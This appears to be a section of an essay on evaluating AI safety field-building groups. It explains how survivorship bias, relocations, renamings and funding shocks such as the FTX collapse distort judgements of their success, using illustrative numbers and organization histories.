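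Registering goals beforehand takes an afternoon. A group in Seoul could write down the three clauses it most wants, how likely it thinks each is with and without its work, and what evidence its work should leave. The probabilities discourage safe goals, since the group can get little credit for a clause it considered 90% likely without its help. Policy changes quickly, and the European AI & Society Fund's grantees valued being able to adapt their plans, so the group should be free to revise the list as long as it dates each change. The funder then has to check the goals of every grantee, including those it doesn't intend to renew.

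Even light requirements add up when a group has three staff and five funders. One grantee told the European AI & Society Fund that the fund's simple applications and reports had been critical in freeing time for work with an impact. Mowshowitz argues that constantly having to justify one's existence distorts what people do, and he favours unconditional grants to people who have earned trust. He also wants funders to reward exceptional past work, which they can do fairly only if somebody has found out what that work achieved. One careful study every few years would show this better than a long annual form. If the funder pays for the study on top of the grant, the group loses only the time its staff spend answering questions.

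## Organizations that closed, moved or changed

A study conducted every few years misses the groups that close before anyone studies them. This creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a set of organizations by only those that still exist. Suppose donors started 20 AI safety groups in European and Asian cities in 2019. By 2026, eight remain, and four of those have changed a rule. Someone who contacts every group with a working website will find that half succeeded, but those four are only one in five of the groups founded.

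A funder who started ten more groups at €300,000 each would expect to pay €600,000 per success at the higher rate and €1.5 million at the lower one.

The estimate of one in five may also be wrong, because it assumes that the 12 closed groups achieved nothing. If three of them changed a rule before closing, the true rate is seven in 20, or 35%. If six did, the rate is 10 in 20, the same as among the survivors, which is roughly what one would expect if groups closed at random. The size of the bias therefore depends on why groups closed, so an evaluator has to record the reasons as well as the dates.

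### Starting from old lists

To avoid the bias, an evaluator needs a cohort of every group that existed on a chosen date, whatever happened to it later. The list has to come from around that date, because one compiled today will leave out groups that people have forgotten. For example, the estimate of 1,100 full-time AI safety workers rests on lists that one person compiled in 2025. The technical list covers 70 organizations founded since 2000 and marks only three as closed. So few closures in 25 years would be remarkable in a young field that depends on grants. The compiler also used the list to chart the field's growth, and any closed groups missing from it would make that growth look faster than it was.

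*Database of orgs relevant to longtermist/x-risk work* (MichaelA, 2021) is a better starting point. In November 2021 it listed more than 130 organizations, with their countries and whether they were still active. MichaelA kept adding names in the comments until June 2023, including Pour Demain, EffiSciences and Condor Camp, a Brazilian project for university students. The database relied partly on memory and aimed for full coverage only of groups in the effective altruism community, so a group in Beijing or Tokyo without ties to that community could easily be missing.

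*The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources* mentions an older directory, from 2012–13, in which many links had already stopped working. A web archive can often show when such a site last changed.

A neglected list can be more useful than a well-kept one for finding organizations that have closed. *List of EA-related organisations* states that it is very out of date, so it probably still includes such groups. The maintainer of a newer database removes groups that are clearly inactive, which helps job seekers but removes evidence an evaluator needs. AISafety.com serves both by keeping a "graveyard" of discontinued projects on its map of the field, according to *Map of AI Safety v2*.

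Grant records also include projects too new to appear in any directory. Longterm Wiki, which copies the Long-Term Future Fund's records, lists a $234,000 grant from January 2022 to try out a London organization that hoped to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold. The entry includes a person's name but not the organization's, so the evaluator would have to trace the person.

When an organization changes its name, an evaluator may count it as closed or count it twice. The neglected list has separate entries for the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk, although the foundation had by then dropped its old brand and adopted the second name. Some funders help by noting name changes in their grant records. Open Philanthropy lists two grants totalling $286,500 to the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative and adds that it is now Pivotal Research.

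### What became of eight groups

The table follows eight groups that started outside the main hubs by 2022.

| Group | Where it started | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Foundation | German-speaking countries | Moved to London, changed strategy and became the Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Concordia AI | Beijing | Active in 2026 |
| Simon Institute | Geneva | Active, with a $400,000 grant in 2025 |
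| Pour Demain | Switzerland | Active, with meetings in Brussels since 2024 |
| Training for Good | Europe | Became Talos Network and narrowed to AI policy |
| Swiss Existential Risk Initiative | Switzerland | Became Pivotal Research and moved its fellowship to London |
| Condor Camp | Brazil | Running in 2023, with more emphasis on AI safety |
| AI Safety Support | Australia | Paused indefinitely |

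Only three of the eight organizations have clearly kept their name, place and subject. Seven still operate in some form, or six if Condor Camp has closed since 2023. The survival rate therefore ranges from 38% to 88%, depending on the definition of survival, which the evaluator should choose before counting.

The closure rate for groups outside the hubs is almost certainly higher than one in eight, because this sample includes only groups whose fate somebody recorded. A student project in Warsaw that stopped answering email, for example, would not be in it.

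Training for Good shows that an organization's survival can depend on a few months of fundraising. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, incubated it in 2021 to train people to work on all kinds of pressing global problems, according to its launch announcement. By late 2024 it had become Talos Network, its founder was leaving to run an AI journalism organization, and it had money only until January 2025. It still needed most of its $2.9 million budget for 2025 and warned that it might have to pause. If the appeal had failed and the organization had closed, its 66 graduates would still have had the same careers up to that point.

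It also shows why a change of subject matters. An evaluator who looks for AI safety groups founded in 2021 would include Talos, but nobody making a list in 2021 would have called Training for Good an AI safety group. Condor Camp likewise began by covering several kinds of catastrophic risk. If evaluators add groups that came to AI safety later but omit those that left it, the cohort will overrepresent groups that had already proved able to adapt. Evaluators can avoid this by selecting groups based on what they were doing at the start.

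### Groups that moved to London

The Effective Altruism Foundation coordinated the effective altruism community in the German-speaking countries until it handed over that role in 2018. Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), the notice announcing the foundation's new name, says the foundation moved to London to attract and keep staff and to work with researchers there and in Oxford.

The Swiss fellowship moved for a similar reason. Pivotal Research (2024) explained that Switzerland had few people working on global catastrophic risks. Its experience also suggested that fellowships alone are a poor way to build a new hub, because they are seasonal and many fellows leave afterwards. The rest of the organization did not move.

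Sorting groups that have moved by their current location can make the hubs look better than they are. Suppose ten groups start in Switzerland and ten in London, and five in each place succeed. Three of the successful Swiss groups then move to London. Sorted by current location, two of the seven groups in Switzerland have succeeded (29%), compared with eight of the 13 in London (62%). Moving takes money and ambition, so stronger groups are probably more likely to leave.

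A funder deciding whether to start groups in Switzerland should therefore count every group where it began. Medical researchers do much the same when they analyse patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if some later switched. A funder assessing whether Switzerland is a good place to run a fellowship should instead credit each cohort to the place where it met. The fellowship's fourth cohort, in 2024, was its first in London, and the seventh met there in early 2026 (Pivotal Research (2025)). The first three cohorts count towards Switzerland's results, wherever their members work now.

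The move also changed the baseline, because London already had similar programmes, as a reader of the announcement pointed out. Someone who narrowly missed a place there had more alternatives than in Switzerland. The fellowship might produce better research in London but make less difference to each fellow's career.

### Why groups close

AI Safety Support offered newcomers advice, coaching and a newsletter, and handled money for small projects. It ran out of funds while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on an application. In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, the person who ran it explains that the fund was slow to decide because it was short of money. A private donor who could have paid for a whole year had hesitated, assuming the fund's silence meant it had doubts about the group. By the time the real reason came out, the person in charge was burnt out and no longer wanted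 to continue, even with full funding.

This is one side's account, and the fund may also have had doubts. If the account is right, the closure is very weak evidence about the quality of the work, since it resulted partly from one funder running out of money and another misreading the delay.

A much larger shock came in November 2022 with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to AI safety. Many projects in low- and middle-income countries froze or effectively died, according to *Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC* (2023), written by someone who had worked on Condor Camp and talked to dozens of organizers in those countries. Some organizers had moved on by the time new money arrived, because they had families to support.

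FTX's collapse probably didn't close groups at random, so the survivors may not be a fair sample. The author's impression is that experimental projects suffered most, and many projects in poorer countries were experimental. A group with several funders, or a founder with savings, could survive with a worse programme than a group that closed, so the survivors may be better connected but no better at their work.

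Funders close too, for reasons that have little to do with failure. In *Closing the LTFF*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund writes that the managers had other work that felt more useful and that some of the grants they had been most excited about carried legal risks.

Other closures do reflect results. The Atlas Fellowship, an American programme for school pupils, said publicly that its programmes had achieved less than expected. It also cited a change in funding and its staff's wish to work on AI safety directly. An evaluator who records only one cause for each closure would lose most of this information, so it is better to record every reason given and who gave it.

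### What closed groups leave behind

A group's effects can outlast it. People who used AI Safety Support's coaching may still work in the field, and the charity behind it went on supporting other projects. The person who ran AI Safety Support started Ashgro, which handles money and administration for AI safety projects. An evaluator who looks only at active organizations would credit these people's work to their current employers.

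An organization's effects are often harder to find after it closes, because the staff who kept the records leave. Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to work on AI safety, spoke to 311 of them before it closed for lack of money in 2025. A reader of its closing notice asked whether Arkose had tracked what those people did next. A closing group could give its contact list and old application forms to a funder or a university, with the applicants' consent, so that somebody could still answer the question five years later.

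A closure is also one of the few chances to see what happens without an organization. If others quickly take over its work, its continued existence would probably have made little difference. The volunteer group AI Safety Quest took on several of AI Safety Support's tasks, and AI Safety Support's online discussion space for researchers could continue without it. Arkose may have been harder to replace, since a comment on its closing notice suggests that no other organization did the same job.

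What happens after a closure is an imperfect guide to a group's counterfactual impact, though, because a shortage of money that closes one group also stops others from replacing it. After FTX collapsed, a student in Brazil may have found no AI safety course at all. If only one course had closed, in a normal year, another might have taken the student. An evaluator who used the outcome after the collapse as the baseline would therefore set it too low and overrate the closed course. That outcome is also weak evidence about the group's early years, when there may have been nobody to take over.

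### Dead organizations in the hubs

Prominent organizations in the hubs have also closed or changed. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, although GovAI, which began there, is still active. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley moved from technical research to advocacy. The 2025 count of the field therefore lists it twice, as a closed technical group and as an active advocacy group.

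A comparison has to treat groups inside and outside the hubs the same way. Suppose donors founded 50 groups in the hubs and the 20 described earlier outside them. Of the 50 hub groups, 25 remain, and ten of those have had a success.

| What the evaluator divides by | Hubs | Outside the hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that remain | 10 of 25 (40%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Groups founded | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

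A new group had the same chance of success inside or outside the hubs, but people who know more of the failures in one place than the other can conclude otherwise. Someone who knows the failures in Prague and Manila but only the famous names in Berkeley will compare success rates of 20% and 40% and conclude that the hubs do twice as well. A local organizer who has forgotten the failures at home but read about those in California might compare 50% with 20% and conclude that the hubs do worse.

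### Who gets evaluated

Even among surviving groups, those with published evaluations are not typical. AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 audited programmes with a published outside assessment. Someone from MATS suggested that it commissioned the assessment because it was short of money, which may well be right. A programme with secure funding gains little from an outside assessment and risks embarrassment. BlueDot, which had raised $35 million, said publicly that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. The audit found no definition of such a role and no figure for how many graduates the percentage was based on.

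It is hard to know which way this selection distorts the record. Funders may have turned the camp down for good reasons, in which case the one programme with a public assessment is worse than average. One commenter on its appeal for money put the chance of that above 30%. A former participant, who had given the camp €5,000 and worked at Apollo Research, replied that a funder's refusal was weak evidence. But the camp may have expected to do well, since few organizations pay for a study they think will hurt them. Either way, its estimate of how many careers it changed can't be applied to the other 16 programmes.

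More evaluations would not solve the problem if programmes could see the results before deciding whether to publish them. In the earlier ML4Good example, chance typically shifts a comparison of 20 admitted and 20 rejected applicants by about 15 percentage points. If many programmes ran such comparisons on courses that had no effect, and published only the positive results, the published effects would average about 12 points. Programmes can prevent this by announcing each study, and the outcome it will measure, before anyone looks up what the applicants are doing.

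Funders who pick a few grants at random for full study can still introduce survivorship bias if they pick only from current grantees. They should sample from every grant made in a given year, including grants to groups that have since closed, and budget for tracing former staff. A former director may be more candid than a current grantee because they aren't seeking a renewal, though one who blames the funder for the closure isn't neutral either.
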